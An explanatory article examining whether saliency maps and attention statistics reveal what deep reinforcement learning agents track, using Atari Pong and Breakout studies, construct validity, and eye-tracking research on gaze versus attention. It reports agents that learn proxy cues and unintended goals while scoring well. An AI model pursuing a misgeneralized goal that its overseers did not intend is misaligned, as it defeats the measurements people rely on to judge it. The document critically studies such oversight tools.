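# Do saliency-based attention statistics show what a trained agent is tracking?

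## What is being claimed when someone says an agent attends to something?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions. The trained system, called an agent, takes in an input from its environment, picks an action, and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. The weights encode the agent's policy, the rule that turns inputs into actions.

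Much of the research on how such agents work uses old Atari video games, and Pong is among the simplest. Two paddles face each other across a screen and knock a ball back and forth. In the standard research version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent gains points when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses points when the ball passes its own. Its input is the screen, 210 by 160 pixels, with no labels showing which pixels are the ball, and it has six possible actions.

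A saliency map gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much it influenced the network's output. If a saliency map of a Pong screen, shown as a heat map, is bright over the ball, a viewer may say that the agent is attending to the ball. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort saliency methods into three families. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter part of the image, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

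Each saliency map covers one moment of play. An attention statistic is a number that summarises many maps, such as the share of saliency that falls on the ball. An attention profile is the set of these numbers for every object the researchers have labelled.

### Why an overseer would want these numbers

People deciding whether an agent is fit for use usually rely on its score, which doesn't show how the agent earns it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame. Some agents trained with hints that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and others trained with random hints. All of them reached human level or better, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The maps also helped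 31 students who watched two of the agents play the brick-breaking game Breakout. Before seeing the maps, 48% of the students picked the agent that used the hints as the more robust player, and afterwards 26% did. This was an easy case, since the researchers had planted the cue and knew where to look.

Attention statistics also take little computation. Relevance propagation takes less than perturbation, which has to run the network many times for every image, and Beylier and colleagues computed their profiles from only 50 labelled inputs. They kept those inputs fixed throughout training, so any change in a profile had to come from a change in the network's weights. An overseer could use this method to follow an agent's profile from the start of training to the end. In Breakout, agents trained with three algorithms, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO, scored about the same, but about 60% of the QR-DQN agents'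 saliency fell on the bricks, against about 20% for the others. When the experimenters recoloured the bricks, the QR-DQN agents played much worse while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before, a difference that was not apparent from their scores in the ordinary game.

### Four claims about the ball

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents on the strength of saliency maps. Every one of them treated the salient area as the agent's focus. Forty went on to explain something about the policy, and three came with any further experiment. "Attends to" makes that step easy to take, because the phrase can stand for claims of very different strength. In Pong there are at least four:

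1. Sensitivity: the network's output changes when the ball's pixels change.
2. Use: the policy uses the ball in choosing actions.
3. Tracking: the network carries an internal state that follows the ball, and it draws on that state in choosing actions.
4. Goal: getting the ball past the opponent is the outcome the agent acts to bring about, including when circumstances change.

Each claim in the list would tell an overseer more about how the agent will behave in a new situation than the claim above it, but does not follow from it.

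Sensitivity is the claim closest to what a saliency method computes. It can be tested by blurring the ball in many ordinary frames, then blurring an empty patch of the same size in the same frames. The claim is false if blurring the ball changes the output no more than blurring the empty patch does. The claim has to specify which output, because many of these networks produce both scores for the possible actions and an estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for each and found that the salient regions were generally very different. In the A2C and PPO agents that Beylier and colleagues studied, the layer used to compute a profile feeds both outputs.

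Sensitivity to the ball therefore doesn't show that the agent uses it. The ball might affect the estimate of future reward but not the action, or it might shift the action scores without changing which action scores highest. A blurred ball also never occurs in real Pong, and as Atrey and colleagues point out, the network's function may not even be well defined on images that the game could not have produced. A test of whether the agent uses the ball has to change the game itself, by moving the ball, leaving everything else alone, and seeing what the agent does. If it acts the same way wherever the ball is, its policy does not use the ball.

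Even when an object affects the agent's actions, a viewer can be wrong about what the agent uses it for. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows this with maps of trained Pong agents.

The maps in that 2024 paper mark all three moving objects, the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is trying to send the ball past its opponent. The same agent thoroughly outplays the opponent in the normal game but cannot return the ball once the experimenters hide the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on it. The paddle is a proxy cue, a feature that works because it usually goes together with the one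 the designers had in mind.

A screen with a missing paddle is unusual, and that alone might disrupt a network. But *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a similar collapse in performance with nothing hidden. An agent trained against an opponent that always followed the ball did no better than random play against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. In cases like these, the maps correctly indicate that the opponent's paddle influences the output, but the explanation of why it does is mistaken.

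A policy can also use the ball without tracking it. For example, a rule might jerk the paddle upward whenever something bright enters one patch of the screen. The ball would trigger the action, but nothing inside the network would follow where the ball goes. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things that people often conflate when they say a system represents something: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that the rest of the system could read, and the system may actually use it. Tracking requires at least that the state carries the information and that the system uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from Harding (2023), that the system must perform its task by using the information its activations carry.

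Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small model that learns to read some quantity, such as the ball's position, from the network's activations. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, networks that learn to predict what a game will show next. In Pong, linear probes accounted for 97% and 98% of the variation in the ball's position. But world models do not choose actions, so this result is only weak evidence about policies, and direct evidence about policies is more limited. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports a first attempt to probe agents that had trained for 50 million frames, and the probes did poorly compared with the paper's baselines.

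A failed probe doesn't refute a tracking claim on its own, because the probe may be too simple. In one layer of one of Zhang's models, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout did worse than always guessing the average, while a small nonlinear probe on the same layer accounted for 91% of the variation. A successful probe can also mislead. Zhang could read the Breakout paddle's position almost perfectly from the raw pixels, so finding it in the network's activations shows little about what the network has learned. For this reason, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its probes with baseline probes that receive only the raw input.

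The tracking claim fails if no reasonable probe beats that kind of baseline, or if editing the state the probe found doesn't change the agent's actions. A change in actions isn't enough to support the claim, though, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will disturb a network. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) therefore compares each edit with a random edit of the same size.

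Allchin trained agents to steer small hidden machines into a winning state. The agents never saw a machine's state but could have worked it out from the symbols they did see. On one class of machines, in which no symbol ever merges two states into one, the probe failed to find the state for 86 out of 103. Most of those failures also came with weak reward, and high reward without the state was rare. So in this setting, a high score was some evidence that the agent was tracking what it should, but not proof.

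Even if an agent tracks the ball perfectly, its goal could be to get the ball past the opponent, to keep the rally going for as long as possible, or to hit the ball into one particular corner. The internal state that follows the ball might be the same in each case. The corner goal is realistic, because *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that agents trained in the usual way perfect a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent cannot return, always aimed at the upper or lower part of the court. Suppose an experimenter stations the opponent in that corner and leaves the rest of the court open. If the agent keeps sending accurate shots into the corner when it could hit the ball elsewhere, its goal is not to get the ball past the opponent.

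The words "accurate" and "could" matter in that test. If the agent just starts missing the ball, it has lost a skill, which is little evidence about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this distinction by defining goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome. Knowing the reward isn't enough to identify the agent's goal either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows that a system can learn an unintended goal even when its designers specified the reward correctly, as long as the intended and unintended goals agree during training.

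The implications between the four claims can also fail in the other direction. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle might track the ball well even though its output hardly responds to the ball's own pixels. In that case, a low attention statistic for the ball would not refute the claim that the agent tracks it.

### Reliability and construct validity

Psychologists have worked on this kind of gap for decades, because they cannot directly observe most of what they want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call a postulated attribute such as anxiety a construct. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct that people take it to capture.

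Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. As long as the investigator only reports the correlation, there is no interpretation to dispute. Once the investigator says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become relevant. The test might instead measure academic aspiration, in which case its scores should correlate differently with sweating caused by an economic threat. Validating the test means working out what each interpretation predicts and testing those predictions.

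Suppose we calculate that thirty percent of the saliency fell on the ball. Saying that the agent attends to the ball is an interpretation of that figure, and others are possible. The ball's colour or sharp edges might attract saliency regardless of what the agent has learned, or the ball might matter only to the estimate of future reward.

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, for example on a fresh set of frames from the same agent, but a perfectly reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl add that stability supports an interpretation only if the theory of the construct predicts stability. If an agent's attention should shift as the ball approaches, a statistic that never changes counts against the claim that it measures attention.

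Agreement between saliency methods is easy to over-read for this reason. Beylier and colleagues repeated their key analyses with gradient and perturbation methods and got consistent results. But all of these methods measure how the same network's inputs bear on its output, so they could all miss the same thing, and their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. Better evidence of validity would come from a measurement that could go wrong in different ways, such as a record of what the agent does when the experimenter moves the ball. Beylier and colleagues accept that attention profiles "alone cannot establish whether attended features are functionally used by the policy", and they pair the profiles with tests of behaviour.

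Cronbach and Meehl also warn against concluding that a test "is valid" without saying how valid it is and for which construct. An attention profile might measure the agent's sensitivity to the ball well but its goal poorly, and evidence that it measures the first would not show that it measures the second.

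## How is an attention statistic computed from saliency maps?

To compute the attention profile of Beylier and colleagues, a researcher has to choose a saliency method, a list of objects, a set of game frames and a way to add up the saliency values. These choices can change which object ranks highest, even when the network stays the same.

Their Atari agents receive four consecutive greyscale frames at a time, each 84 by 84 pixels, so the input contains some information about motion. Three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, process the frames and feed a last hidden layer of 512 neurons, which feeds the outputs. The calculation works backwards through the network in two stages, from the outputs to the last hidden layer and then from that layer to the pixels.

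### Passing relevance backward

Relevance is the quantity that layer-wise relevance propagation passes backward. At the output, it equals the network's output values, and neuron $i$ in the layer below receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and the fraction is neuron $i$'s share of the total contribution to neuron $j$. The shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

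For the Atari agents, an input's contribution to a neuron is the input's activation multiplied by the connecting weight, with negative products counted as zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, one with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, and the other with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. Their contributions are 6 and 2. If the neuron's relevance is 8, the first input receives 6 and the second receives 2.

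If the weight of 2 is changed to −4, that input contributes −4 and lowers the neuron's total from 6 to 2. Despite this large effect, the rule counts the contribution as zero and assigns all of the neuron's relevance to the other input. An object that influences the agent by suppressing a neuron therefore receives no relevance through that neuron. For agents that control a simulated arm, whose inputs can be negative, Beylier and colleagues use a variant that doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, so the suppressing input would receive negative relevance.

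The layer next to the pixels needs a different rule, for a reason that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explain. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product with any weight is zero and it could never receive relevance. Both teams therefore use squared weights in this layer and ignore the pixel values:

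$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} R_j$$

This rule makes the saliency map somewhat less precise. In the main network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, each first-layer neuron covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the rule spreads the neuron's relevance over the patch in the same pattern whatever the patch shows. If the patch contains a small ball, the rule assigns part of the relevance to the black pixels beside it.

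### From neurons to objects

Once the relevance has reached the last hidden layer, Beylier and colleagues keep the smallest set of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of it. This saves computing time and removes some noise. For each neuron they keep, they set its relevance to 1 and every other neuron's to 0, and pass that relevance down to the pixels. The result is a separate map for each neuron. They then add up the map's values over the pixels of each object:

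$$R_o^{(k)}(x) = \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $k$ is the neuron, $x$ is the input and $P_o$ is the set of pixels labelled as object $o$. To get the profile, they multiply each of these sums by the neuron's own relevance to the output, add the results over the set $S$ of neurons they kept, and average over the set $X$ of inputs:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k^{\text{(output)}}(x) \cdot R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

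Suppose the researchers keep two neurons for one input, with relevance 6 and 3. In the first neuron's map, 0.30 of the total saliency is on the ball and 0.10 is on the opponent's paddle. In the second neuron's map, 0.10 is on the ball and 0.40 is on the paddle. The ball's value is 6 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10 = 2.1, and the paddle's is 6 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.8.

The ball's percentage depends on which total it is divided by. If the ball and the paddle are the only labelled objects, the ball has 54% of the labelled total. But it has only 23% of the two neurons' combined 9 units of relevance, because more than half went to the background, which is not on the list of objects. The published formula doesn't divide by either total, so anyone who reads that an object has 60% of an agent's attention needs to know what the 60% is a share of.

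The result also depends on which outputs the saliency calculation starts from. Lapuschkin and colleagues start from the output for the highest-scoring action alone, while Beylier and colleagues start from all the outputs. Starting from all the outputs means that an object could add to the profile even if it affects only the scores of rejected actions. The same object would receive no saliency if the calculation started from the chosen action.

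### The same statistic from other saliency methods

A gradient map takes the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to each pixel:

$$S(x) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

Greydanus and colleagues point out that the definition is clear but the maps can be hard to interpret, because the input change that most affects the output may not look like anything that happens in the game.

Their own method blurs one small region at a time. It mixes the original frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$, using a mask $M$ that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance:

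$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The saliency of the region is half the squared distance between the network's action scores $\pi_u$ before and after the blur:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \right\|^2$$

Squaring the distance gives large effects more weight. If blurring the ball moves the action scores by a distance of 2 and blurring the paddle moves them by 1, their saliency scores are 2 and 0.5, so a twofold difference in distance becomes a fourfold difference in saliency. The maps are also coarse, so a small ball's saliency will spread well beyond the ball. The mask has a standard deviation of 5 pixels on a frame 80 pixels wide, and Greydanus and colleagues calculate one score for every fifth pixel in each direction.

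When Beylier and colleagues calculate profiles with these methods, they measure changes in the last hidden layer instead of the outputs. They take absolute values, normalise each map and add up the saliency within each object. They do not weight neurons by their relevance to the output, so a neuron that barely affects the action can still contribute a lot.

The omitted background matters more in Beylier and colleagues' custom version of Pong, where the gradient and perturbation methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. They take this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. Its profile is easier to read, but a sharp map isn't necessarily accurate, and an agent could have good reason to use empty space, for example to find a gap.

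### Sums, means and the size of objects

*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an earlier version of the profile, which averaged relevance over an object's pixels, leaving out pixels with zero relevance. The later version sums the relevance instead.

This can reverse the ranking. For example, a Breakout frame might have a ball of 4 pixels, each with a relevance of 0.05, and a wall of bricks covering 600 pixels, each with a relevance of 0.001.

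| Object | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Bricks | 600 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.001 |

Summing the saliency gives the bricks three times as much attention as the ball, while averaging it gives the ball fifty times as much as the bricks. The network and the saliency map are the same in both cases.

Both calculations are valid. The sum measures the total relevance an object receives, and the mean measures how concentrated that relevance is. But the sum favours large objects so strongly that a map with the same value at every pixel would give the bricks over 99% of the labelled total. The mean over non-zero pixels can change even when an object's total does not. If the bricks' 0.60 fell on just ten pixels and the other 590 had none, their mean would rise to 0.06, higher than the ball's.

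Some evidence suggests that an object's size affects its share of attention. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on their custom Pong with the ball doubled in size and the paddles unchanged. The larger ball had a substantially higher share even before training, when the network could not have learned anything about it. The agents' attention to the paddles also fell during training, and the researchers attribute the overall change partly to the measurement and partly to a real shift in strategy. With only three agents in each condition, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

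The 2024 paper also measures attention to combinations of objects. For each neuron, it sets a threshold at 25% of the highest mean relevance of any object. If the means are 0.08 for the ball, 0.03 for the agent's paddle and 0.01 for the opponent's paddle, the threshold is 0.02, and the neuron counts towards the combination "ball and agent's paddle". The statistic for a combination is the total output relevance of the neurons that count towards it, averaged over the inputs (150 frames in this study).

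At a threshold of 50%, the neuron in this example would count towards the ball alone, and at 10% it would count towards all three objects. Read literally, the formula also requires every object outside the combination to have a relevance of exactly zero, in which case this neuron would match nothing. The appendix suggests a looser rule that ignores any object below the threshold. The appendix also plots the results for thresholds from 0 to 1 and shows that they depend on the value chosen.

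A combination statistic could distinguish between networks that have the same ordinary profile. For example, a network in which half the neurons respond to the ball and half to the paddle may have the same profile as one in which every neuron responds to both, but only the second has neurons that could compare the two positions.

### Which objects and which frames?

In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues label the ball, the agent's paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. Eye-tracking researchers similarly choose areas of interest, the regions within which they count looks. Anything without a label cannot appear in the result. The Breakout labels omit the gap that an agent opens in the wall, for instance, and a list of objects cannot easily include a distance or a speed.

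The statistic also depends on how finely the list divides the screen. In the invented example, the bricks had a larger sum than the ball, 0.60 to 0.20, because the researcher counted them as one object. If the researcher had labelled sixty separate bricks of ten pixels each, every brick would have had a sum of 0.01, far below the ball's 0.20.

Beylier and colleagues tested some of this with one trained agent that parks a simulated car. They labelled 100 observations at four levels of detail, from whole objects such as the car down to every geometric shape in the scene, and added errors to the labels. Removing objects changed the profile more when the labels were coarse, while swapping labels changed it more at the finest level.

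The choice of frames is just as important. The fixed set of inputs contains 50 frames, drawn from a pool of 60 made up of three frames from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents. Every input had to show all the labelled objects, with none overlapping. These conditions make the sums easy to interpret, because every object can receive relevance and no pixel belongs to two objects. They also exclude much of the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the labelled objects include fruit, which is on screen only some of the time, so the profile describes only those moments. In Pong, the conditions exclude frames in which the ball overlaps a paddle.

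The choice of action matters most at the moment of contact and just before it. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest action values in Breakout, as a fraction of the highest. In a fully trained network, the gap was close to zero for most of the game and jumped when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to move. An average over 50 frames may include few such moments, and the formula gives them no extra weight.

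An average can also show a pattern of attention that never occurs. In one Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues examined, saliency centred on the agent's own paddle as the ball approached and on the ball after the agent had hit its winning shot. An average over both periods would show attention divided between the paddle and the ball.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the averaging rule can matter. The study used 50 recorded traffic scenarios to test whether driving agents attend more to other road users when the risk of collision rises. It measured attention weights, which are part of the network's own computation and not a saliency map, but summarising them raises the same problem. Pooling the moments from all the scenarios substantially understated the relationship. The relationship was clear when the researchers calculated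 a correlation within each scenario, applied a standard rescaling, and averaged the results. A likely reason is that a busy street and an empty one differ in many ways besides risk, and pooling lets those differences blur the pattern within each drive.

The number of frames appears to matter less. Beylier and colleagues varied it from 5 to 200 and found that the values changed but the overall pattern held even for small sets. When they repeated the Breakout analysis with new frames collected at each measurement, the ball and brick figures for the DQN and QR-DQN agents differed at some points during training, but the final profiles were similar.

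### An earlier statistic: Breakout during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already followed saliency through training in 2019, with a statistic that corrects for size:

$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_F / A_F}$$

Here $R_o$ is the sum of the relevance on the object and $A_o$ is its area in pixels, while $R_F$ and $A_F$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. An object whose share of the relevance equals its share of the area scores 1. In the invented example, if the relevance over the whole 84-by-84 frame sums to 1, the ball scores about 353 and the bricks about 7. The score also depends on where the researcher draws the object's boundary. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the ball with two extra pixels on each side. For a 2-by-2 ball, this increases the area from 4 pixels to 36, and if the extra pixels had no relevance, the score would fall from 353 to 39.

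They trained six networks to play Breakout and saved each one 200 times during training. They then took 500 frames from a game played by a fully trained network and calculated relevance for every saved network on those frames. A network early in training never digs a tunnel through the wall, so its own games could not have shown whether it responds to one. They counted the ball only when it was below the bricks, and the paddle only when its rectangle didn't overlap the ball's. They defined the tunnel as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

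Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play moderately well, and relevance on the paddle followed a few training periods later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after 40 to 50 of the 200 periods and levelled off around the 80th. The researchers interpreted this as a shift towards tunnel-building, a strategy that lets the ball bounce above the wall and score repeatedly.

They also changed the network and its training. A network with only one layer after the convolutional ones picked up the ball and paddle early but never the tunnel, and it returned the ball only three times out of four. With a larger replay memory, the store of past moments the network learns from, the shift to the tunnel came later and more abruptly.

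The tunnel result depends heavily on the method. A tunnel's pixels are black, so they could have received no relevance without the special rule for the first layer. When the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the tunnel received no saliency in any of the six networks, and most of the saliency near the ball fell around it rather than on it. Gradient maps alone would have shown no sign of the new strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation gives the clearer picture. Trained agents do dig tunnels, which supports this conclusion, but their behaviour was already known, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

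### Comparing saliency with human gaze

Another kind of statistic can be computed without a list of objects. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely agents' saliency maps resemble maps of where expert human players look. The researchers trained 540 PPO agents on six Atari games and made the saliency maps with the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues. The human data came from players who had enough time to consider each frame. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict human gaze on any frame, because agents reach situations that experts rarely do. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze, which is high for this kind of model.

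For 100 frames from each game, they compared the agent's map $P$ with the predicted gaze map $Q$ in two ways. The correlation coefficient treats all mismatches alike:

$$CC(P,Q) = \frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma_P \, \sigma_Q}$$

where $\sigma(P,Q)$ is the covariance of the two maps and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are their standard deviations. The researchers also wanted a measure that would not penalise an agent for responding to things people keep in mind without looking at them. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where a lower value means a closer match:

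$$D = \sum_{p} Q_p \log\left(\frac{Q_p}{P_p + \epsilon} + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $p$ ranges over all pixels, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each pixel's term is weighted by human gaze, so the penalty comes mainly from pixels where people look but the agent's saliency is low. Saliency where people don't look still raises the penalty indirectly, because each map sums to one and this leaves less saliency for the places where people do look.

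The average correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Agents trained from different random starting points had very similar maps (average correlation 0.924), so the measurement was reliable. Similarity to human gaze also rose with the game score during training (average correlation 0.813). Across other algorithms, agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps (average correlation 0.631 over five games).

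An untrained network already had more than half of the final similarity to human gaze. The correlations with game score during training are based on ten points per game, and almost anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with the score. As a control, Guo and colleagues included a map that marks whatever is moving. On average, similarity to this map correlated much less with the score, at 0.404. But in Breakout the correlations were 0.641 for motion and 0.664 for human gaze, too close to show that human-like attention mattered rather than attention to motion.

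Comparing saliency maps with human gaze can still provide a check that comparing saliency methods with one another cannot, since gaze data come from people, not the network. If an agent's map leaves out an enemy that every expert watches, a researcher has good reason to investigate. Guo and colleagues compared the agents' maps with human gaze on frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, which suggested that the agents had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, they were more human-like, and in one example the saliency fell on the ghost that the agent then ran into. The researchers took this to mean that the agent had the right information but a poor policy. However, a nearby ghost may dominate both the saliency and gaze maps whatever the agent has learned. Guo and colleagues recommend treating such findings as hypotheses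 to test by changing the game.

Comparing a saliency map with human gaze cannot establish the map's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what drives the network's output, because an agent may rely on something that people ignore. For example, some Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. An accurate map of such an agent would highlight the paddle and score badly against the gaze of a player who watches the ball, while a misleading map that highlighted only the ball would score well. Guo and colleagues found a similar divergence in Breakout when they trained agents to give distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. The saliency moved to the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at, and similarity to human gaze fell. If those maps were accurate, the low similarity reflected a real difference between the agents and people rather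 than a fault in the maps.

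## Does where people look show what they are attending to?

Comparing a saliency map with human gaze assumes that people attend to what they look at. The psychologists Just and Carpenter gave this assumption its best-known form in 1980, and eye-tracking researchers have argued about it since.

The assumption is attractive because people see fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so they have to keep moving their eyes to take in a scene. They do this about three times a second. Researchers call the quick jumps saccades and the pauses between them fixations. Most modern eye trackers film the eye and estimate from the image where it is pointing.

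Just and Carpenter's eye-mind assumption, quoted in *Feedback beyond accuracy*, is that the eye stays on a word "as long as the word is being processed". If that is right, the time readers spend looking at each word measures how long they take to process it, and researchers can follow comprehension without interrupting them with questions. *From eye movements to scanpath networks* attributes the rapid growth of eye tracking to this assumption.

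A looser version of the claim has good support. According to *Eye Movements and Fixation-Related Potentials in Reading*, a fixation in reading lasts about 250 milliseconds on average, and its length depends on how common and predictable the word is. This would be hard to explain if the eyes moved on a fixed schedule. But readers also process part of the next word before their eyes reach it. Researchers have measured how far ahead they see by garbling all the text outside a small window that moves with the reader's gaze. In English, people read more or less normally if the window covers three or four letters to the left of fixation and 14 or 15 to the right (Matzen, Stites and Gastelum, 2021, *Studying visual search without an eye tracker*).

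*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* describes a continuing dispute over whether readers process words strictly one at a time or several in parallel. If they process several at once, the time the eye spends on a word also reflects the processing of other words.

Researchers now use eye tracking to study much more than reading, including driving and web design. The general assumption is that people look at what they attend to and attend to what they look at. Experiments have found exceptions to both claims.

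### Attention without gaze

People can shift their attention by moving their eyes (overt attention) or without moving them (covert attention). Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study covert attention systematically, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*. In a dark room, he kept his eyes on a pinhole of light and found that he could still choose to attend to another region.

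Helmholtz relied only on his own experience, but Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, used reaction times. In one of their experiments, 12 volunteers kept their eyes on the centre of a screen, where an arrow pointed left or right. About a second later, a letter appeared seven degrees to one side, well outside the fovea, and the volunteers pressed a key as soon as they saw it. In 80% of trials with an arrow, the letter appeared on the side the arrow indicated. On other trials, a plus sign replaced the arrow and gave no information about the side.

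The volunteers took 249 milliseconds on average to respond when the letter appeared on the expected side, 266 after the plus sign, and 297 when it appeared on the unexpected side. They used the same key for both sides, so the arrow could not have helped them prepare a particular hand movement. Eye movements don't explain the difference either. In an earlier version with careful monitoring, the eyes moved by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not change the result. Posner and his colleagues did not monitor eye movements as carefully in all their later experiments, but they gave the same instructions and training.

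The researchers also told the volunteers which of ten letters was likely to appear, to check whether advance information of any kind would speed people up. This made no real difference to reaction times, which were 267 milliseconds when the information was right, 270 when it was wrong and 274 when there was none.

People might also press sooner, on weaker evidence, when something happens where they expect it. In another experiment, eight people had to report whether a square of light was above or below a line. They were faster at the expected location and made no more errors there, so they were not just trading accuracy for speed. But in a pilot study, people who had to press a key for digits and do nothing for letters made many false presses at the expected location. Reaction time is therefore a good independent measure of covert attention only if the task prevents such hasty responses.

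People can also attend to just one of two things that a single fixation covers. In *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017) flashed two small stimuli, one above the other, for periods such as 130 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move from one to the other. When the stimuli were close together, the same fixations supported correct answers about either one over the whole session. But on any one trial, people answered correctly about only one of them, and even a perfectly accurate eye tracker could not have shown which one they were attending to.

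### Gaze without attention

People can also look directly at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location.

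Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it can affect even careful, skilled people. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They suggest that the experts had learned to filter out anything irrelevant to matching the prints.

The radiologists probably were attending to the place they looked at, because they were searching it for nodules, but they missed the object there. An eye tracker can record that someone looked at a region, but the person may be taking in only the features that matter to the task. This can have serious consequences in radiology. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) covers five radiology papers, and the unexpected objects in them included clinically important findings, such as a large breast mass.

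Most people have read to the bottom of a page and realised that they took in nothing, although their eyes moved along the lines. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's minds wander for around 20% to 40% of the time they spend reading. A researcher who counted every fixation on the text as attention to it would be wrong for much of the reading time.

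The same work describes the cascade model of inattention, which suggests a way to detect these lapses. According to the model, a reader who stops attending to the text becomes less sensitive to properties of the words, such as how common they are, and this then disrupts their understanding of sentences and of the text as a whole. An attentive reader should spend longer on rare words than on common ones. If that difference shrinks, the reader's mind may be elsewhere, even if they spend the same total time looking at the page. Detecting the change requires fixations on many words, so this test is better suited to whole passages than to single moments.

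### How often do gaze and attention separate?

Defenders of eye tracking accept these results but argue that they matter little for most research. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that in such tasks gaze and attention are usually in the same place, or attention has already moved to where the eyes are about to go. On this view, covert attention is often just the first stage of looking and separates from gaze only for a moment. Matzen and colleagues agree that a shift of attention typically precedes a saccade, and add that few tasks make people fixate on something other than what they are attending to, apart from experiments where people are told to attend without looking.

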